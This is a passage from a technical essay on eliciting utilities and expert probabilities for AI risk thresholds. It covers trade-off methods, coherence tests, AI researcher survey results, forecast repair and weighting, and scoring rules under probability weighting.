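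For a longer scale, Blavatskyy recommends a mixed procedure with only two trade-off steps. The respondent then considers a gamble between the first and last outcomes, and names the chance of the last outcome that would make the gamble as good as getting the middle outcome for certain. That chance has a weight of one half, whatever her weighting function. The analyst uses this chance instead of 50% in the remaining certainty-equivalent questions. If answers to every type of question are equally noisy and the weight π is at most 1/2, this procedure is more efficient once the scale has 19 or more outcomes.

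But every later answer then depends on a single probability-equivalent answer. In Wakker and Deneffe's averages, the probability with a weight of one half would be 70% for years of life and 56% for money. If part of that difference comes from how people respond to the probability scale, the error carries into the later answers.

Bleichrodt and Pinto simulated how errors in the answers would affect their results. Random errors with a standard deviation of 5% in the answers led to errors of less than 5% in the weights. But these were average weights for the whole group, and many individual errors cancel in an average, so a single panel member's weights would be less accurate.

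### Very small limits and extinction

The break-even probability is a ratio of utility differences, so the analyst can find it by counting trade-off steps. If the good deployment is one step better than the status quo and the catastrophe is nineteen steps worse, the break-even probability is 1/20, or 5%.

Measuring a limit of one in a million on a single scale would take a million equal steps, but a series of increasingly fine scales takes only about sixty questions. The first sequence has ten steps, running from the good deployment to the catastrophe. The second uses reference outcomes that are closer together to divide the first of those steps into ten smaller ones. Each new sequence makes the scale ten times finer, so six sequences are enough, and nobody has to imagine a one-in-a-million chance. If each sequence adds an independent error of 10%, the final limit is off by about 25%. If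 each one instead makes the limit 20% too high, the errors multiply and the final limit is about three times what it should be.

These questions require outcomes between the status quo and the catastrophe. Different death tolls provide such outcomes, but none lies between a disaster with a few survivors and extinction. Someone who cares about future generations may consider the gap between those two larger than the gap between the status quo and the disaster with a few survivors.

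The analyst can try to measure the gap by reversing the question. He fixes extinction and the few survivors as the two water outcomes and has the respondent adjust a grid outcome until it makes up for the difference. If no grid outcome is good enough, he has to make the extinction branch less likely. The probability then differs from the one used in the rest of the sequence, so the weights no longer cancel. For people with such views, an equal-tails lottery equivalent is probably the best question available, though it is coarse.

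The respondent's reference point can distort the measured utilities even with ordinary death tolls. Suppose she regards 3,000 deaths a year as normal. In the power-grid example, the sequence from 2,000 to 5,000 then starts among gains and ends among losses, which prospect theory weights differently. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a step among the losses covers about 28% more utility than a step among the gains, although the analyst records them as equal. The analyst can avoid this by starting the sequence at the death toll she regards as normal and making every later outcome worse. Bleichrodt and Pinto thought their students might have seen all the lifespans in the experiment as losses, because every one was shorter than the students expected to live.

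### Whether the weight stays the same

The cancellation in the trade-off method works only if the respondent gives the fixed probability the same weight in every question. *Range-Fixed Trade-Off Method* (January 2026) challenges that assumption. The gap between a question's best and worst outcomes widens as the sequence continues, and earlier experiments suggest that people weight the same probability differently when more is at stake.

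In the power-grid example, the outcomes range from 0 to 2,900 deaths in the first question and from 0 to 5,000 in the last, while the respondent's steps shrank from 900 deaths to 600. The analyst inferred that deaths matter more to her when the toll is high. But she would give the same answers if every death counted equally and the weight on the water attack rose from about 0.53 to 0.63 as the range widened.

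The proposed remedy is to add a third outcome and keep the best and worst outcomes fixed. In the experiment, one option paid 6,000 yuan with a 10% chance, x₀ with a 50% chance and nothing otherwise. The other paid 5,000 yuan, x₁ and nothing, with the same chances. If π₁ and π₂ are the weights on the best and middle outcomes, the two options are equally good when

π₂[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = π₁[u(6,000) − u(5,000)].

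The range is always 0 to 6,000 yuan, so both weights should stay the same as x₀ and x₁ change.

Fifty-five people went through both methods, a week apart and in random order. The fitted power of the utility function averaged 0.830 with the fixed range and 0.640 with the ordinary method, and 47 of the 55 people had a higher power with the fixed range. At these averages, half the top amount would have a utility of about 0.56 with the fixed range and 0.64 with the ordinary method. The direction agrees with the criticism, since weights that fall as the range widens would make utility look too curved. But the two methods also differed in their probabilities, their reference amounts and the number of outcomes in each option, any of which could have contributed. The experiment is a good reason to check the assumption, but it doesn't show how large the error is in the ordinary method.

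Another dispute, over whether the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the others, does less damage. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, found no evidence that it does, with estimated changes in weight between −3% and 3%. If they are right, rank-dependent utility is wrong about how people weight outcomes, and the equal-tails formula above loses its justification. The trade-off method still works because its subtraction is valid for any weights that stay the same from question to question, even if they don't add up to 1.

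### Choosing a method

Unless noted, the last column of the table gives the number of questions needed to find three utilities between a best and a worst outcome. Each "question" means finding one point at which the respondent considers two options equally good. Finding that point by having the respondent make choices, as in the 2026 experiment, takes about five or six choices.

| Method | What it assumes | What breaks it | Questions |
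|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Ratings equal the utilities that the person would use for gambles | Any difference between the two, even in someone who satisfies expected utility | 3 |
| Certainty equivalent | Expected utility | Probability weighting, including extra weight on certainty | 3 |
| Probability equivalent | Expected utility | Probability weighting, a reference point that moves to the sure outcome, or extra attention to the probability scale | 3 |
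| Lottery equivalent | Expected utility for gambles without a sure option | Probability weighting | 3 |
| Equal tails (lottery-equivalent form) | A weighting function that is nearly straight between the tails | A strong bend in the middle of the function | 3 |
| Trade-off | The same weight in every question, and graded outcomes | Weights that change with the range, or a reference point inside the sequence | 4 |
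| Trade-off, then weights by Abdellaoui's 2000 procedure | As for the trade-off method, and unbiased probability answers | As for the trade-off method, or extra attention to the probability scale | 7, including three weights |
| Trade-off, then weights as in Bleichrodt and Pinto | As for the trade-off method, and a good estimate of utilities between steps | As for the trade-off method | 4, plus 1 for each weight |
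| Certainty equivalents at one probability, as in Abdellaoui and colleagues | Prospect theory and a particular shape of utility curve | A reference point that moves to the sure outcome, or the wrong curve | 10 to 12 for gains, losses and loss aversion |
| *Range-Fixed Trade-Off Method* | The same weights whenever the best and worst outcomes are fixed | Weights that change even within a fixed range | 4 |

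## Checking stated probabilities against the laws of probability

Utilities determine only the risk limit. The regulator compares that limit with an estimate that comes from experts, and an expert's probabilities can be as inconsistent as utilities. But probabilities are easier to test. An expert's answers should obey the laws of probability regardless of her values or attitude to risk, so the analyst can check them without a theory of choice.

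### Five tests in order

In an invented example, a regulator wants to know how likely it is that criminals will use a certain AI model in a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage within a year. Farah, a malware specialist, answers questions about such a "major attack" at different points in a long interview. Her answers are worse than a real expert's would be, so that each test reveals an error.

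| Test | What Farah estimates | Her answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | A major attack within a year; no major attack within a year | 4%; 92% | Add up to 100% |
| Narrower event | Any major attack; a major attack by a ransomware gang | 4%; 6% | The gang's attack is no more probable |
| Longer period | A major attack within one year; within three years | 4%; 3% | The three-year figure is no lower |
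| Parts and whole | The first major attack mainly hits banks; power companies; hospitals; anyone else | 2%; 2%; 1.5%; 1.5% | Add up to 4% (hers add up to 7%) |
| Chain of steps | A gang tries; the model gives it working help, if it tries; it breaks in, if it gets that help; the damage exceeds $1 billion, if it breaks in | 50%; 40%; 50%; 20% | Multiply to 4% (hers multiply to 2%) |

The tests run from those that need few answers and assumptions to those that need many. If Farah fails the complement test, she may have misunderstood what counts as a major attack, and asking her to estimate a chain of four steps would waste her time. But the complement test is weak for rare events. An expert who gives 0.1% for an attack and 99% for no attack misses the required total by only 0.9 percentage points, yet her second answer implies a 1% risk, ten times as high as her first. The analyst should compare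 the two implied risks, which are 4% and 8% for Farah, instead of checking the sum.

People often rate the narrower event as more likely than the broader one because detail makes a story more convincing, and a ransomware gang is easy to picture. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. The three-year risk can't be lower than the one-year risk, though it may well be more than three times as high, since attackers and models improve.

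The parts must not overlap or leave anything out. There could be several major attacks in a year, so the questions are about the target of the first one, and "anyone else" covers the remaining targets.

Each estimate in the chain after the first must be conditional on the earlier steps. If Farah gives the share of all break-ins that cost more than $1 billion, rather than the share among break-ins made with the model's help, the product is meaningless. Because the product covers only attacks that follow these steps, it contradicts the direct estimate if it is higher. If it is lower, there may be other routes to the same harm, so the analyst should ask Farah where the other 2% comes from. If a different assessor estimates each step, as Koessler and colleagues suggest for biological attacks, no single person's answers can fail this test, so at least one assessor should also estimate the overall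 probability.

Conditional forecasts can also be checked against unconditional ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will backslide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Someone who agrees and thinks rapid progress is 40% likely must put the overall chance at 0.4 × 25% = 10% or more. Without the condition, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The two forecasts are compatible because a median forecast of no change still allows a 10% chance of change.

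The analyst has to be sure that the numbers in such a check are probabilities of the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a plain probability and later corrected it, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. An expert could be certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid", so the figure doesn't measure how probable she thinks rapid progress is.

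### A bet that loses whatever happens

The traditional reason for caring about such contradictions is the sure-loss argument. Suppose Farah treats her probabilities as fair prices for bets, so she would pay or accept $4 for a ticket that pays $100 if a major attack happens. The analyst sells her one such ticket on each of the four parts, for $2, $2, $1.50 and $1.50, and buys a ticket on the major attack as a whole from her for $4.

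| Farah's payments | If a major attack happens | If none happens |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the four part tickets | −$7 | −$7 |
| Sells the ticket on the whole | +$4 | +$4 |
| Collects on the part that happened | +$100 | $0 |
| Pays out on the whole | −$100 | $0 |
| Total | −$3 | −$3 |

She loses $3 in every case, although she considered each price fair. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti also proved the converse, that nobody can build such a set of bets against prices that obey the laws of probability.

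Farah's inconsistent estimates are a problem for the regulator even if no money changes hands. With a limit of 5%, the model passes on her direct estimate of 4% and fails on the 7% from the parts. The argument therefore holds even though Farah could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction. She could also avoid the loss by buying only at low prices and selling only at high ones, which would be a reasonable way to express that she doesn't know the risk exactly. Testing her estimates doesn't require real bets, and paying experts based on their answers introduces distortions of its own.

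### Splitting and grouping

Farah's failure on the parts is a very common one. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain it by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support s(A), and the judged probability of A against an alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the parts of an event brings to mind possibilities the person had overlooked, so the support for the parts adds up to more than the support for the whole. In one experiment, Stanford students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. The estimates for the separate causes were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

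The formula also implies that P(A, B) and P(B, A) always add up to 1. People can therefore pass the complement test and still fail badly when an event is split into parts, so an analyst who runs only the complement test, the easiest one, may be falsely reassured.

Experts show the effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient to 52 doctors and asked each for the probability of one of four possible outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%.

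Grouping causes a different problem when people divide 100% among the categories on a form. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the answers are biased towards equal shares. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

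A simple version of this idea makes the stated probability a mixture of belief b and an equal share among n categories:

stated probability = (1 − λ)b + λ/n.

If an expert believes a catastrophe is 2% likely and λ is 0.2, she states 11.6% when the only categories are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". With five levels of harm she states 5.6%, and with ten levels 3.6%. Each set of answers adds up to 100%, so no test within a single form would reveal that the categories changed her answer. To detect this, the analyst has to split the panel randomly in half and ask both halves about the same event, using different categories for each.

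### Very small probabilities

The answer format matters most where limits are strictest. The most extreme comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of existential risks, by Ezra Karger and colleagues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI in that study differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between formats. That is about the difference between 2% and 1 in 50 million. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other low-probability events.

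Nobody knows which format gave the better answers. Without examples, people may use 1% or 5% to mean "unlikely". Or the examples may have pulled answers down towards the probabilities they showed. A respondent who sees only one format could pass all five tests with either number, so at least one question should appear in both formats, well apart. A form that accepts only whole percentages cannot record limits near one in a million.

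Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though quantitative training could reduce it. They also observe that participants who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher numbers, and take this as a sign that further examples wouldn't make their answers radically lower. This is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI may think about it more.

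### The AI Impacts question variants

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016. They gave each respondent one of three wordings of a question about extinction.

| What respondents estimated the probability of | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
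| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the loss-of-control question is narrower than the general one, yet its median answer was twice as high. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, with 162 people answering the narrower question and 149 the general one.

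The doubling of the median overstates the difference. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents cross the middle. The means are a better guide. They differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points, but with so few respondents that was only about 1.8 standard errors.

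Each person saw only one of the three wordings, so no one gave contradictory answers. But the survey assigned the wordings at random, so comparing the groups' means can still reveal incoherence. If everyone would have given the narrower event a probability no higher than the broader one, the group asked about the narrower event would have had a mean no higher than the other group's, apart from chance. Its mean was higher, so some people must have been ready to give incoherent answers, provided that they read the questions as intended.

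A comparison of means can't show which people were incoherent or how many. One person can contradict herself by at most 100 points, so a gap of 3.2 points in the means requires at least about 3% of people to be incoherent, but almost everyone could be. Finding no gap would be even less informative, because a larger number of coherent answers could hide many contradictions.

The answers to the 100-year question pass the test for longer periods. Their mean was 1.8 points below that of the undated question, which is the right direction, and the medians were equal. Someone can coherently give both events 5% if they think almost all the risk falls within the century.

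Most respondents also answered a question about impact, which allows a sharper test. They assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category got 9% on average, while the three extinction questions averaged 16.5%, weighted by the number of respondents. Almost the same people answered both, so differences between groups can't explain the gap. Assuming that such machines will exist should, if anything, have raised the probability given to the worst category.

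A commenter on *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, a discussion of the results, pointed out that the answers are consistent if some respondents think severe disempowerment would be good. A few may, but support theory offers a simpler explanation. The impact question names four alternatives to disaster, while the extinction questions name none. A drift towards equal shares would also make the impact answers lower than the extinction answers, since an equal share is 20% with five categories and 50% with two. In the mixture formula, λ = 0.25 and a belief of about 5.3% would reproduce both averages. But two adjustable numbers can fit almost any pair of averages, so this only shows how strong the drift would have to be.

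AI Impacts ran a newer wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, only about two points higher than in 2023, so the median may again have jumped between round numbers. All three wordings together had 1,489 respondents and a mean of 18.2%, so the other two combined must also have averaged close to 18%. But one of those two could have been well above 18% and the other well below, so these figures don't show whether the narrower question still draws higher answers.

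Answers to the survey's questions about timing differ even more. In 2023, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do so for every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. In the newer wave, the dates were 2042 and 2098. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both sets of 2023 answers into one estimate, 2073, which hides the conflict that a regulator would need to know about.

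Wording may not explain all of that gap. Respondents had considered several specific occupations before they estimated a date for every occupation, and Grace and colleagues suggest that this could have changed the respondents' expectations. They also suspect that some people thought about when companies would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be possible. Two question formats allow a cleaner comparison. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half gave its probability by a given year. Both formats measure the same probability curve, yet the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away in one and 34 in the other.

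These comparisons cannot reveal a bias that all the wordings share. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects to how the survey frames its questions. If he is right that the framing makes disaster seem more likely, the estimates from every version could be too high and still agree with one another.

### The 2026 Delphi study

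Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a format that prevents some contradictions. For each risk in their field, 272 experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This was a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025, in which the experts answered anonymously, saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own answers.

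An expert who divides 100 points among levels of harm and puts 20 on "catastrophic" must put 80 on the other levels, so she passes the complement test. Harm that is "at least severe" can't come out less probable than catastrophic harm, and the probabilities of the parts of the scale always add up to the probability of the whole. Averaging several experts' points preserves these properties, because the averages also add up to 100. Medians taken separately for each level might not add up to 100.

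But the levels leave a gap between severe financial losses, which run from $100 million to $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic minimum from $10 billion after pilot tests, because some existing risks cause more damage than that each year. An expert who expects a $50 billion loss has no correct level to assign her points to, and checking that they total 100 doesn't reveal the problem.

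The levels don't match the legal definitions either. On the study's scale, California's figure of 50 casualties is "substantial" harm and its figure of $1 billion is "severe". The probability of a catastrophe as California defines it would include the full probability of some levels and an unknown part of the probability of others.

The format allows no check between risks. The study covered 24 of them, and they overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under "dangerous capabilities" and under "weapons and cyberattacks", which had average catastrophe probabilities of 21.5% and 21.0% if organisations and governments continue as they are. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. The probability that at least one of them leads to catastrophe must be no lower than the largest single figure, 21.5%, but it could be anything from there up to 100%. If the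 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, it would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. One more question, about the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030, would have made the test possible. It would work best if applied to each person's answers separately, because the experts rated only risks they knew about, and the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. Averages from different groups of people can conflict even when every individual is coherent.

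The study used only one time horizon and no chain of steps, so its answers can't be tested for coherence over longer periods or across successive steps. Experts answered for two scenarios, and the average probability for dangerous capabilities was 21.5% in the first and 12% in the second, where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Each figure is conditional on its scenario. If those were the only two possibilities, the overall probability would lie between the two figures, at about 17% if the scenarios were equally likely. A regulator who compares either figure with a limit assumes that she knows which scenario will occur.

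Answers may have drifted toward equal shares here too. An equal split over five levels gives each one 20%, close to the highest averages for catastrophe. With the drift of 0.25 from the AI Impacts illustration, someone who thought a catastrophe impossible would still give it 5%. Even with mitigations, the average for catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks. The experts may have believed this. Forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues note that one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the experts' averages were too high. Giving a second group of experts three or eight levels would have been a better test.

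### Measuring and repairing incoherence

When an expert's answers conflict, the analyst should first show her the conflict and let her revise her answers. If she can't or won't, the analyst can compute the smallest change that makes the answers coherent. The size of that change also measures how incoherent they were.

Take Farah's estimate for the whole, 4%, and her n = 4 parts, which add up to 7%. The gap is g = 3 percentage points. To minimise the sum of the squared changes, spread the gap equally over all n + 1 answers:

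g / (n + 1) = 3/5 = 0.6.

The whole rises to 4.6%, and the parts fall to 1.4%, 1.4%, 0.9% and 0.9%, which also add up to 4.6%. The distance between the old and new answers is g/√(n + 1), or about 1.3 points. If a part had been only 0.3%, this rule would have made it negative, and the analyst would have had to set it to zero and spread the rest of the gap over the others.

This repair lowers Farah's total error whatever happens, if each probability is scored by its squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. If there is no major attack, her total error falls from 0.00285 to 0.00267. If the first major attack hits a bank, it falls from 1.88285 to 1.88267. The improvement is 0.00018 in every case because every possible outcome also satisfies the rule that the parts add up to the whole, and moving straight towards the set of coherent answers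 brings Farah closer to all of them. *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2009) proves a similar result for a broad class of scoring rules.

The guarantee covers only the total error. If no attack happens, the error in the estimate for the whole, which is the estimate the regulator wanted, rises from 0.0016 to 0.0021. Squared error also barely distinguishes a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

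The analyst could instead minimise squared changes in the logarithms of the answers, so that doubling 1% counts as much as doubling 10%. The whole then becomes about 6.2%, because raising one answer by half is a smaller change on this scale than cutting each of four answers by a third. With a limit of 5%, the model fails after this repair but passes after the earlier one. This repair also loses the guarantee, since the total error rises to 0.0049 if no attack happens.

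The right repair depends on how the errors arise. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1979) treats stated probabilities as noisy readings of a coherent set of beliefs, so the least reliable readings should change most. Asking the same question repeatedly can show how reliable the answers are. If Farah answers 1%, 2% and 4% on different days, her errors are roughly proportional to the size of her answers, and the logarithmic repair makes more sense. But both repairs assume that her errors are random. If splitting the event into parts led her to overstate their probabilities, a repair that moves the probability of the whole event towards their sum carries some of that overstatement into the final estimate.

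### Whether coherent experts are more accurate

Lindley, Tversky and Brown worked out how to reconcile an individual's conflicting probabilities, but they didn't test whether this improves forecasts. Later researchers tested it, and some also gave more weight to people with coherent answers when combining a group's answers.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election. Adjusting the forecasts to be coherent, while giving more weight to more credible judges, produced better results than simpler methods of combining them. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked for extra, logically related probabilities to measure each person's coherence. They adjusted each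 person's answers to be coherent and gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. In two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

Intelligence analysts benefited too. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that average error fell by 61% after they made each analyst's answers coherent and then combined them. Combining answers usually reduces error on its own, so the improvement can't all be attributed to making them coherent.

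*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed six experiments and found that weighting judgments by coherence can improve accuracy, but that the most aggressive weighting sometimes reduces it. The paper distinguishes tasks where an answer must be coherent to be correct, such as combining statistics by Bayes' rule, from tasks where coherence is only a clue that a person knows the subject.

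Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe is one of the tasks where coherence is only weak evidence of accuracy. All these experiments used questions with known answers, and most of the questions were not about rare events. Someone who answers 0% to every question about catastrophe is perfectly coherent but may not have thought about it at all. A language model used as an estimator would have the same problem if it gave the same number for every question.

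Suppose three experts put the risk at 0%, 4% and 10%, and making their answers coherent means moving them by a distance d of 0, 1.3 and 2.7 points. The simple average of their estimates is 4.7%, but weighting each expert by e^(−d) lowers it to 1.3%. The weights favour low estimates because small probabilities can differ from one another by only a few points. For rare events, the analyst should measure incoherence by ratios, decide beforehand how to treat answers of zero, and report the unweighted average alongside the weighted one.

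## Eliciting probabilities from people who do not maximise expected utility

An expert can pass every coherence test with numbers she doesn't believe. She may lower a risk estimate to protect her employer, or give consistent figures to end the interview sooner. Paying her for accuracy gives her a reason to be honest and careful, but it also turns a question about probability into a choice between gambles. Someone who weights probabilities may then prefer to state a number far from her belief.

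### The quadratic rule

A scoring rule determines a forecaster's payment from the probability she states and what then happens. The rule is proper if she maximises her expected payment by stating her real belief. The oldest, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is quadratic. If the top payment is $1 and she states a probability q, she receives

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

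Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, gives the standard proof that honesty pays best. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²).

The slope of this expression with respect to q is

2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q).

Her expected payment rises as q increases towards p and falls as q increases beyond p, so she does best to state q = p.

The proof assumes that she cares only about her expected payment. Suppose instead that her utility is linear in money but she weights probabilities as in the earlier calculations. If she states anything below 50%, she receives more when the event doesn't happen. Under rank-dependent utility, that better outcome has a weight of w(1 − p), and the worse one has the rest. The gamble is worth

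w(1 − p)(1 − q²) + [1 − w(1 − p)][1 − (1 − q)²].

This is the previous formula with 1 − w(1 − p) in place of p, so her best report is

q = 1 − w(1 − p).

With the median weighting function from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, w(0.99) is about 0.91. Someone who believes an event is 1% likely therefore does best to state about 9%.

| Her belief | Her best report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 8.8% |
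| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 40% | 50% |

The distortion is proportionally largest for rare events, such as the catastrophes that a risk threshold covers. If the limit is 5%, a model that she considers 1% likely to cause a disaster would fail, because she would state 9%. An analyst running the additivity test could also wrongly conclude that her beliefs are incoherent. If she divides the 1% equally among four kinds of target, she does best to state 4% for each, and these add up to 16% rather than the 9% she states for the whole.

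The figures for 0.1% and 1% are rough because the weighting function is least reliable near 0 and 1, but the reported probability is already four times too high for a belief of 5%.

Anyone whose belief lies between about 36% and 64% does best to state exactly 50%. Experimenters see too many answers of 50% under the quadratic rule, and *Lossed in translation* points out that classical expected utility models can't explain them. Expected utility predicts only a milder pull towards the middle in people who are averse to risk. For example, a forecaster whose utility is the square root of her payment does best to state 3.6% for an event she considers 1% likely. Smaller payments can reduce the effect of risk aversion, but not that of probability weighting, which distorts the report even when utility is linear. Changing to another proper rule doesn't help either, because the same weight replaces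 p in its formula.

The quadratic rule also gives forecasters little reason to be precise about small risks. A forecaster who believes p but states q lowers their expected payment by (q − p)² times the top payment. With a top payment of $100, a forecaster who believes 0.1% but states 1% loses less than one cent on average.

### Matching probabilities and Karni's mechanism

The matching probability is the known chance of a prize that a person finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if an event occurs. Suppose Farah, the invented malware specialist, would win $100 if a major cyberattack happens within a year. The analyst asks what chance q of winning $100 in an ordinary lottery would be just as good. If nothing has a utility of 0, she finds the two equally good when

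w(p)u(100) = w(q)u(100).

The utility of $100 cancels. Since w always rises with probability, w(p) = w(q) only if q = p. Her answer therefore matches her belief, however strongly she weights probabilities, as long as she weights known and unknown chances the same way.

In 2009 the economist Edi Karni analysed a way to pay for honest answers to this question. Farah states q, and the analyst then draws a number r at random between 0 and 1. If r is less than q, she gets the bet on the attack. Otherwise she gets a chance r of winning the same prize. Suppose she believes the probability is 4% but states 10%. If the analyst draws 7%, she gets the bet, which she thinks has a 4% chance of winning, when she could have had a 7% chance. If she instead states 1% and the analyst draws 2%, she gets a 2% chance and gives up the bet, which she thinks has a 4% chance. Whatever the analyst draws, she never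 gets a better chance, by her own estimate, than she would by stating 4%.

She can reach the same conclusion by working out her overall chance of winning, which is

qp + (1 − q²)/2.

The slope is p − q, so the chance is highest when q = p. Reporting honestly is therefore best whether she considers each possible draw separately or combines them all into one number.

Healy's *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice* presents the mechanism as a list. Each row offers a choice between the bet on the event and a known chance of the prize, and the analyst pays out one row at random. Healy explains that such lists need only the assumption that people never choose dominated gambles, which are worse whatever happens. The rows don't have to be equally likely to count, which helps with rare events. If r can be anything from 0 to 1, stating 1% instead of 0.1% costs Farah an average of 0.4 cents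 on a $100 prize. If the analyst draws r only from between 0 and 2%, it costs her an average of 20 cents. But she may take the range as a hint about the right answer.

In another version of Karni's mechanism, called the clock, the known chance rises until the respondent prefers it to the bet. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared the two versions and found that the clock gave more accurate beliefs when enough respondents were naive. Risk experts may be less naive than the general public, but few will have seen a mechanism like this.

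### Payment in lottery tickets

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, keep the quadratic formula but pay in chances of winning a prize. The analyst calculates Farah's squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the attack happens and q² if it doesn't. He then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the error is smaller than that number. Her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if the attack happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, so her overall chance is

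1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

This is highest at q = p. The only possible outcomes are the prize and nothing, so anyone who wants the best overall chance of the prize should report her true probability. Her utility for money doesn't matter, and neither does her weighting function, because w(chance) rises whenever the chance does.

The binarised rule requires the respondent to combine her belief and the ticket chances into one overall chance. If she weights the attack first and then values the tickets like money, her best report for a 1% belief is 9% again. Healy shows that Karni's mechanism needs a weaker assumption, because the respondent can compare the two options in each row without combining probabilities.

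Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under the binarised rule. They told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and asked them to report it, so an honest student only had to repeat the number. The prize was $8, each student gave ten such reports, and about 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. They told students in every version that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning.

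| What students knew about the payment | False reports, all chances | False reports, chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the rule, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the numbers were the least honest, and 85% of them gave at least one false report. When the true chance wasn't 50%, more than half of their false reports fell between the true chance and 50%. In another version, students saw their chance of winning only after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When Danz and colleagues removed the question about belief and just asked students to choose between the pairs of chances, most still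 did not choose the best pair.

Someone who believes an event is 1% likely may be tempted to state 11%. Doing so raises her chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the event happens, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it doesn't. This looks like a good trade, although it lowers her overall chance by one percentage point. Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that difficulty with calculating the overall chance accounts for only a quarter of the false reports, so giving people a calculator doesn't solve the problem.

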